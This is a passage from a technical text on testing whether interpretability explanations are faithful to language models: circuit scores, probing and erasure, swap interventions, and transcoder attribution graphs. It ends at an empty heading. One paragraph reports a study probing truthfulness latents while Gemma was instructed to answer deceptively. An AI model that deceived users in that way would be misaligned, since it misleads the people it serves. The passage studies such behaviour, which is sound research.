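The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits do the task better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far they are from matching the model, so 0 is best. Suppose one method has f values of 0, 1 and 1 at k = 0, 0.5 and 1, and another has 0, 1.4 and 1. With straight lines between the points, the first gets a CPR of 0.75 and a CMD of 0.25. The second gets a better CPR, 0.95, because its f rises above 1, but a worse CMD, about 0.31.

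The table shows some of the CMD results. The gradient methods estimate the effect of ablating each edge. The path version averages gradients at points between the altered and the original input, much as Integrated Gradients does.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ablating each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
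| Gradient, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Gradient, optimal ablation | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Gradient, altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gradient averaged along a path, altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The path version did best on average on both scores. Measuring each edge's effect exactly was not reliably better than estimating it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples for this slow method, and that the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Finding circuits with the altered prompt generally worked better than finding them with a mean or an optimal constant, but the test also used the altered prompt. On a fifth model, trained to contain a known circuit, the simple gradient method identified the true edges slightly better with mean ablation (0.78, where 1 is perfect) than with the altered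 prompt (0.73).

Both areas give very little weight to small circuits. If every circuit with up to 1% of the edges fails completely and every circuit with 2% or more is perfect, the CMD is only 0.015. A CMD of 0.02 therefore does not show that a circuit small enough for a person to read would work.

Later entries improved the scores, especially CPR. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that averaged four methods and raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from 1.85 to 2.43, while CMD stayed at 0.03. One method can have a CPR far above 1 and a CMD near 0 because the benchmark builds a separate circuit for each score. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) explains that CPR circuits take the edges with the highest positive scores, while CMD circuits take those with the largest scores of either sign. That paper's correction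 to the gradient estimates beat both gradient methods on both CPR and CMD in five of six settings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which modifies the gradients, on Llama 3.1 and got the best CMD on three of five tasks.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns its attributions by training, reports much larger CPR gains, from 45.9% to 343.0% over the runner-up. According to *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, most of that lead on the benchmark comes from overshoot. On that paper's own tasks, Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR and the worst CMD. The objection follows from the CPR formula regardless of who raises it, because leaving out components that lower the right answer's score always increases CPR.

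*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes CMD because a method that correctly finds such negative components will include them early, which lowers f and worsens its CMD. This is a fair criticism of how the benchmark selects edges for small circuits. But CMD is the better guide to faithfulness, because the negative components are part of what the model computes and a method scores better on CPR by leaving them out at every size.

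## Swapping internal values to test probes and latents

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour even if its parts have the wrong labels. Researchers usually choose a label such as "negative judgement" by reading activations. To test it, they change the internal value it describes and check whether the output changes as it should if the label is correct.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

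In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained a probe to tell past from present tense using the resulting network's sentence vectors. Its accuracy was 82.79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Probing accuracy was 82.93% for a network of the same design trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences.

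Probe accuracy therefore did not show whether the task required tense. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors that both networks started with. With random word vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to about 63%, but remained above chance and nearly the same for both networks.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by erasing the information. They applied the test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides:

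1. Train a linear probe to read a property from the activations.
2. Remove the direction w that the probe relies on, by computing h′ = h − (h·w)w, where w has length 1. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) turns (3.0, 0.5) into (0, 0.5).
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no new probe does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the erased activations to the model's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
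5. Compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

A probe predicted with 85.12% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.25% for always giving the more common answer. Erasing that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.00% to 94.21%. But erasing fine-grained part of speech, such as whether a word is a plural noun, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 12.31%.

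In those runs, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.46%, so the model may make slight use of phrase starts. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that an earlier part of the model may use phrase boundaries. The test would miss this because it covers only what happens after the erasure.

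### Erasing too much or too little

The part-of-speech result overstates how much BERT relies on that information. Elazar and colleagues removed 585 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and removing 585 random ones already cut accuracy to 56.47%. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with LEACE, a newer method that removes all linearly readable information about a property while changing much less of the activation. Removing the 45 directions LEACE needed cut word prediction accuracy to 70.96%, against 94.01% for 45 random directions. BERT therefore does use part of speech, but removing other information probably caused much of the original drop. They did not retest phrase boundaries, but that earlier result is fairly reliable because removing too much is unlikely to hide an effect.

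Many studies make the opposite mistake and remove only the single direction that the probe found. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, illustrates this with an activation that stores a value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, removing it leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. If the model was using the first copy, its behaviour collapses even though y is still present. If it was using the second, its behaviour doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model does not need y.

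Jiang found both patterns in small networks. On a task about nested brackets, removing one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, yet a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. On a task of reporting whether a string so far contains an odd or even number of ones, removing one direction reduced no network's accuracy by more than 4.9%. When Jiang kept removing directions until probes failed, a Mamba-2 network lost 97% of its above-chance accuracy after an average of 66 removals, while removing 66 random directions did not reduce its accuracy.

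Erasure with linear probes can still miss information. In one run on the odd-or-even task, a related network solved the task as well after erasure as before, although a newly trained probe did hardly better than chance. Either the network did not need the information at that layer, or it stored the information in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Using a probe to choose SAE latents can also miss the latents to which the model's output is most sensitive. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked an SAE's latents by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each latent. The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 latents.

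Ablating 16 latents that ranked high both for the probe and for estimated effect on the model's answer changed 13% of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. The gap between the shared and probe-only latents was smaller on statements not used to choose them, at 12.2% versus 8.5%. The shared latents also had an advantage by design, because they were selected partly for their estimated effect on the answer.

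Even the latents that have an effect may not represent what the probe is named for. In a test on 800 statements, ablating the shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the answers became no more accurate. The latents influence the answer, but ablation alone cannot show that they represent whether a statement is true.

### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention tests the meaning of a value more closely, because the explanation has to predict which new output will appear. The test works as follows:

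1. Choose a base prompt and a source prompt.
2. Run the model on the source prompt and record the value of the feature under test. The feature can be a latent, a direction or a group of either.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, overwrite the feature with the recorded value, and let the later layers finish.
4. Work out what the explanation predicts for this swap, and compare that with the model's output.
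5. Repeat for many pairs of prompts.

The score is the share of correct predictions:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps

In the film example, moving the "negative judgement" latent between two harsh reviews should change nothing, so even an irrelevant latent would pass the test on that pair. High accuracy is therefore informative only if many of the pairs differ in the value being tested.

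The prediction in step 4 requires an explicit account of how the model computes its answer. For questions about cities, Mueller and colleagues propose that the model first identifies the city and the requested attribute, then retrieves the city's country, continent and language, and finally outputs the requested one. If that account is right, the model should have an internal value for the country that researchers can swap without changing the language.

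### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this kind of separation with a dataset of five entity types, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, each with at least four attributes. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, adapts the test to latents. It encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies selected latent values from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the residual stream. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

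Suppose Paris activates a "France" latent at 2.0 and a "French" latent at 1.5, while Tokyo activates "Japan" at 1.8 and "Japanese" at 1.2. Swapping only the two country latents gives Paris the values "France" 0, "Japan" 1.8, "French" 1.5 and "Japanese" 0. In practice the latents have no labels, so Karvonen and colleagues train a mask to select which ones to copy.

Two scores measure the result:

Cause = share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the source's value

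Isolation = share of prompts about another attribute on which the model keeps the base's value, averaged over the other attributes

RAVEL score = (Cause + Isolation) / 2

Suppose that, on 100 prompts for each attribute, swapping the country latents changes the country as intended 80 times, leaves the language the same 60 times, and leaves the time zone the same 90 times. Cause is then 0.80, Isolation is (0.60 + 0.90)/2 = 0.75, and the RAVEL score is the average of the two, 0.775.

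The plain average scores useless interventions too highly. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on a similar pair of goals, changing the target fully and leaving everything else unchanged, but combines the two scores with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either score is low. The table applies both formulas to the example and to two extreme cases.

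| Intervention | Cause | Isolation | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the country latents | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.774 |
| Change nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Swap everything about the city | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A RAVEL score near 50% is therefore no sign of partial success, and readers need to see Cause and Isolation separately.

The highest possible Isolation score also depends on the model. Huang and colleagues found that country and language were hard to separate with any of the five supervised methods they tried, and they point out that some attributes may not be separable in the model at all. If a model computes the language from the country, swapping a correctly identified country feature will change both, which counts as a failure on Isolation, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of that model could not score 100%.

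### How SAEs score on swaps

Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding features in Llama2-7B. The table shows some of their RAVEL scores, in per cent, on unseen entities and on unseen prompt wordings. Each score is for the method's best layer.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Swaps everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
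| SAE | Latents that a linear classifier uses to read the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions that a probe uses to read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | Directions trained so that swaps change the target | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, but also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scored slightly below the roughly 50% that an intervention would get by changing nothing. The latents may not be the only cause, because inserting an imperfect reconstruction can change the model's answers even before anyone changes a latent, which lowers Isolation. The linear classifier may also have picked latents that are easy to read but that the model hardly uses, as happened with the truthfulness probe. The mask in SAEBench avoids this second problem because its training rewards successful swaps. The DAS methods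 are also trained on the kind of intervention that the test scores, which partly explains their lead over the SAE.

A supervised dictionary gives a fairer estimate of how well swaps can work. Researchers build it from prompts with known attributes, so each direction corresponds to a labelled concept. If swaps work well with these directions and poorly with SAE latents, the model evidently stores the concept in a usable form and the SAE has not isolated it. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda made this comparison on the IOI task in 2024. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the result as showing that SAEs can give weaker control over behaviour than supervised dictionaries. Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger tested open-source SAEs on factual knowledge in GPT-2 small, also in 2024, and found that the SAEs were poor at separating facts that can be changed independently.

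Supervised dictionaries contain only concepts that researchers already thought to label, so they cannot replace SAEs. They are a useful standard for judging SAEs on those concepts.

### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A successful swap can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can produce the predicted output through a route that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

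hidden activation = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · (first unit) + 2 · (second unit) + 1 · (third unit) = x

The third unit alone determines the output. The first unit holds x, but nothing later in the network uses its value. The second unit could affect the output, but it is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input.

Now swap along the direction that combines the first two units equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the swap adds (4/√2) · v = (2, 2, 0) to the base:

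(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0 · 3 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5

The output is 5, as it would be if v carried the input. The difference between the two inputs comes from the first unit, and the swap writes part of it into the second unit, which never receives it in a normal run. Swapping the second unit alone would do nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name movers use this signal to avoid that name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but the original circuit study found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search this MLP, and separately the residual stream after layer 8, for a single direction that carries the signal. They swapped it between prompts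 that differed only in the order of the names. If the direction carries the signal, the swap should make the model favour the wrong name:

effect of a swap = 1 − (logit difference after the swap / logit difference before)

An effect of 0% means no change on average, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Effect | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
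| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, without the part that later layers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP looked important on its own, but swapping the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly helped the model give the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore also eliminated most of its effect. The MLP turns 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on anything downstream. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

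In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Even the toy network gives the first objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the network's hidden layer makes v the faithful direction and the other two a disconnected and dormant pair, so which directions count as used depends partly on how the network is described.

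The same defence is harder to make for GPT-2, because the relevant values belong to separate components and a comparable rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream. One could still say that the MLP carries the signal in two directions whose effects normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because their argument implies that almost every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Either way, the MLP as a whole does not deliver the signal in a normal run, so it would be unfaithful to explain the model's behaviour by saying that it does.

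### Maps that can fit any explanation

A more general problem is how researchers match an explanation to a model. Causal abstraction is a formal account of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. It uses a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and the algorithm counts as an explanation if swapping the values of those variables has the same effects in the network as in the algorithm. DAS searches only for linear maps, so each variable has to correspond to a direction or a group of directions.

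The definition does not require the map to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. Passing the swap test with such a map therefore provides no information about the network.

A small invented case shows how the map can do the work. A network computes x1 OR x2, and its hidden layer simply holds (x1, x2). A false explanation claims that it first computes BOTH, which is 1 if both inputs are 1, and ONE, which is 1 if exactly one of them is, and then outputs 1 if either variable is 1. An unrestricted map can label the four activations to fit:

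| Hidden activation | BOTH | ONE | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Moving BOTH = 1 from the last row into the first requires an activation that the map labels BOTH = 1 and ONE = 0. That activation is (1, 1), and the network outputs 1 as predicted. The combination BOTH = 1 and ONE = 1 never occurs, so the map can assign it any unused activation that makes the network output 1. With this map, every swap succeeds even though the network never computes BOTH.

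A linear map could not do this here, because no weighted sum of x1 and x2, with or without a constant, is 0 on the first three rows and 1 on the last. Allowing only linear maps therefore rules out this false explanation, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. That assumption fails in some small networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites recurrent networks that learned clearly non-linear representations when trained to repeat sequences of symbols. It reports no known example, as of August 2025, of a pretrained large language model in which a variable with a causal role had a non-linear form.

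Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default for language models, and anyone who uses a more flexible map needs to show that it isn't performing the computation itself. A useful check is to fit the same kind of map, with equal effort, to an algorithm known to be wrong. Linear maps can still mislead, though, because the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was a one-dimensional linear map.

### From a possible effect to ordinary use

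Swapping a value may change the output as predicted on the tested inputs even if the model does not rely on that value when nobody intervenes. Erasing the value does not always rule this out. In the toy network, erasing the misleading direction v from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output drops from 1 to 0 because the erasure also writes a value into the dormant unit. The direction therefore passes both the swap and erasure tests.

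A better test traces the value through an ordinary run. The researcher removes the part of the direction that the next step ignores, then repeats the swap. If the effect survives, the remaining part should also vary with the concept in unaltered runs. In the toy network, v fails when the researcher removes the first unit, because the second unit never varies.

The last step is to identify the components that read the value and check that the swap works through them. For IOI, Makelov and colleagues computed the direction in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other. They derived it from the name movers, without searching for a swap that changed the final answer. Swapping along this direction had an effect of 111.5%, which is good evidence that the name movers use this information. They could run this check because earlier work had identified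 the name movers. When a latent's readers are unknown, researchers have to find them first.

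## Checking whether a replacement model takes the same steps

Transcoders make it easier to find out which later latents read a given latent. While an SAE rebuilds an activation, a transcoder imitates the computation that turns an MLP's input into its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave it the same form of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but trained its output T(x) to match the MLP's output instead of the input x:

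training loss = ‖MLP(x) − T(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the latents' values)

Between an SAE latent before an MLP and one after it lie thousands of neurons, and the strength of the connection changes with the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the direct connection between two of its latents at the same token is a fixed number. If the earlier latent writes direction d and the later one reads direction e, then

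contribution to the later latent = (value of the earlier latent) · (d·e)

If the earlier latent has value 2 and d·e is 0.5, it adds 1 to the later latent's input.

Dunefsky and colleagues replaced MLPs with transcoders in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and measured the rise in loss. The transcoders did at least as well as SAEs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders and SAEs on a model whose true output directions are known. The transcoder's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.465 for the SAE's.

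*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that moving from SAEs to transcoders brings a new risk, because a transcoder can predict an MLP's outputs correctly but compute them in a different way. An SAE that explains the activations, by contrast, gives a valid account of what they contain, even if an awkward one.

### From transcoders to an attribution graph

The most detailed attempt to check this comes from the AI company Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones:

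predicted MLP output at layer L = sum over layers k from 1 to L of D(k→L)·z(k)

Here z(k) lists the values of the latents at layer k, and D(k→L) contains the directions they write to layer L. The replacement model uses these predictions in place of every MLP and keeps the original attention modules. An error at one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up. With the largest transcoder (10 million latents), the replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's top prediction on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes easy tokens. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own tasks, so the two figures are not comparable.

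A replacement that disagrees with the model this often is a poor guide to any single answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt.
2. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they took in that run.
3. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the original MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

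The local replacement model now matches the original exactly on that prompt because the error terms add back whatever the transcoders fail to capture, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. The exact match is therefore no evidence of faithfulness, as with the error nodes in circuits of SAE latents.

The attribution graph is a diagram of this local model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path runs from Jordan's name through latents about basketball, and another from "plays" and "sport" through latents for sports in general. Both raise the score of "basketball". Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces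 the behaviour explained by about 20%.

The graphs leave out parts of the computation, as their creators acknowledge. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally", a model will tend to predict "Sally" after the next "Aunt". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given. The graphs also omit latents whose suppression affects the output. When the prompt was a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what led the model to refuse.

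### How much influence comes from error terms

An error term has no inputs in the graph, so a path traced back to one ends without an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues measure how often this happens using two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines concisely. The first step in computing either score is to ignore the signs of the edges and scale the inputs to each node to add up to 1.

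completeness = average share of a node's input that comes from tokens and latents, weighted by the node's influence on the output

replacement score = share of the output's influence that traces back to input tokens through latents alone

Suppose a graph has a single chain, from a token to latent A, then latent B, then the output. A, B and the output each get 80% of their input from the previous node and 20% from an error term. Completeness is 0.8. The replacement score is 0.8 · 0.8 · 0.8 ≈ 0.51, because a path counts only if it avoids the error terms at every step.

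Without latent B, and with the same share of error at each node, completeness stays at 0.8 but the replacement score rises to 0.64. The replacement score is therefore higher for shorter paths, even when the model itself takes more steps.

Ameisen and colleagues report completeness and replacement scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 and 0.61, respectively. Per-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter paths may account for some of the gap in replacement scores. On a prompt about capital cities, its average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders.

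Shortening may also hide interactions between latents on the same prompt about capitals. With per-layer transcoders, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark activate one another over several layers, but the cross-layer graph contains no such exchange. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the exchange also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here.

A drop in the replacement score can still signal that a transcoder no longer matches its model. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) changed one fact stored in a model without updating its cross-layer transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and completeness by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about unedited facts. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that both scores improved for Qwen3-8B-Base when a transcoder could spread a fixed number of active latents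 freely across layers. Such gains mean that error terms carry less of the influence. But a transcoder that predicted every MLP output perfectly through the wrong computation would have no error and would score 1 on both.

### Olah's repeated data point

Olah built a small example of exactly this failure. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one, using two neurons per number:

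y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most training inputs are mostly zeros. A transcoder trained on this data learned these same two latents for each number, so it was faithful.

Olah then added one input that kept recurring, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...). The faithful transcoder needs three active latents to handle p. The new transcoder found a cheaper solution, a single latent that recognises p and writes out all of p at once:

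output of the new latent = p · ReLU(λ · (p·x) − b)

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the latent has value 3 − 2 = 1 on p, so it gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...). On (1, 0, 0, ...) its value is 0, and the ordinary latents produce the output. The ordinary latents also shifted so that they no longer activate on p.

The sparsity penalty discourages active latents, so training favours one latent over three that give the same answer. Olah found that memorisation needed both repeated data and sparsity pressure, and that the product of the two determined whether it appeared. Repeating p in 5% of the training data was enough to cause it. The original model gives p no special treatment, so a researcher reading this transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised p.

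The original and the replacement differ near p. Given (1, 1, 0.9, 0, ...), the original returns the input unchanged. If the replacement's ordinary latents stay off, its memorising latent has value 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 and returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, ...), so changing one input has changed three outputs.

A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are:

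| | Original: x1 | x2 | x3 | Memorising latent: x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the difference between the two tables to the training loss:

Jacobian penalty = ‖J of the MLP − J of the transcoder‖²

Computing the full tables for a large model would take a lot of compute, but comparing their effects on random vectors gives the same penalty on average. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising latent, though a few of the other latents remained slightly inaccurate.

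Olah calls the work preliminary and raises two problems. A transcoder could lower the penalty without taking the same steps as the model, by using latents that have large weights but are barely active. These change the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity loss. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be the wrong goal, because models seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each neuron would then help represent several concepts, and part of the Jacobian would be a side effect of that sharing.

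### Jacobians in language models

In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared Jacobians on the 18-layer model by cosine similarity. Transcoders appeared to become less faithful as they grew larger. This is partly because a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions. Lindsey and colleagues loosened this limit by replacing the latents with small matrices that switch on for certain inputs, and got a substantially higher similarity at the same L0.

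The similarity can be low in other models too. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a value of about 0.3 at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Latents that closely copy a single neuron reached 0.3 on their own, while all the others together reached about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the other latents do not help explain how the model behaves locally.

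The Jacobian result alone does not establish that. An MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so a copied neuron matches it easily, while a latent for a pattern spread over many neurons may not. But their second test supports the same conclusion. They kept only the most active neurons and trained a small correction to the output. This replacement had a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

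### Shortcuts across layers

The Boolean toy model mentioned earlier shows how a cross-layer transcoder can learn a shortcut. The researchers set the model's weights by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

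The second layer has one:

output = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e and h are 1, f and g are 0, and the output is 1. If only one XOR is true, the sum is 1 and the output is 0.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 inputs, and both reconstructed the model perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second layer read the four intermediate values, as in the original. With enough sparsity pressure, the cross-layer version used no second-layer latents. Instead, eight first-layer latents acted as a lookup table. Four of these each activated for one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The original cannot work this way, because removing its second-layer neuron removes the answer.

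The usual sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. It concatenates all the directions a latent writes and penalizes the length of the resulting vector. A latent that writes a direction of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2. Four latents that each write a direction of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when an early latent writes later results than when new latents become active.

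The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, which makes a lookup table easy to learn, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers also looked for signs of the problem in real language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had active latents spread fairly evenly across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, almost all the contribution to the top prediction came from latents in the first two layers.

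They then compared graphs for a passage of the MIT software licence, where Gemma predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and none of 20 control prompts. Pushing them below zero changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these latents and linked "sell" almost directly to the words of the licence, as if the model had memorised it.

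Nobody knows the true computation in this case, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer graph could be correct. The experiment on the invented licence favours the per-layer graph, because memorising one text would not explain an effect on another.

Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two published cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They think this suggests the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But a latent that correctly represented work shared by several layers would also not resemble a single neuron.

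### Forcing an intermediate value

Suppose a model computes z = a AND b in one layer and z AND c in the next. A replacement model also computes z, but it computes the final output in one step, as a AND b AND c, without using z. The table shows what happens when an evaluator forces z to 1 in both models.

| a, b, c | Normal output of both | Original with z = 1 | Replacement with z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
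| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The original and the replacement give the same output on all eight inputs when z is not forced. When z is forced to 1, their outputs differ on three of the inputs, because the original's output then depends only on c, while the replacement doesn't use z.

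*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that researchers call a cross-layer transcoder faithful when its outputs match the original model's, although matching outputs establish only behavioural fidelity. This objection applies to the 50% agreement figure. However, Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness by whether the two models respond alike to changes in their internal values, and a test of that kind separates the two mechanisms in the table.

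The intervention has to disturb the right thing. On the input (1, 1, 1), a single cross-layer latent might write both z and the final output. If the evaluator switches off everything this latent writes, the output falls to 0 in both models, but only because the evaluator has overwritten it directly. If the evaluator switches off only what the latent writes to z, the original's output falls to 0 and the replacement's stays at 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. When attention is frozen, their experiments are almost bound to confirm a direct connection between two latents, so the informative test is whether the knock-on effects also follow.

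### How far perturbation tests reach

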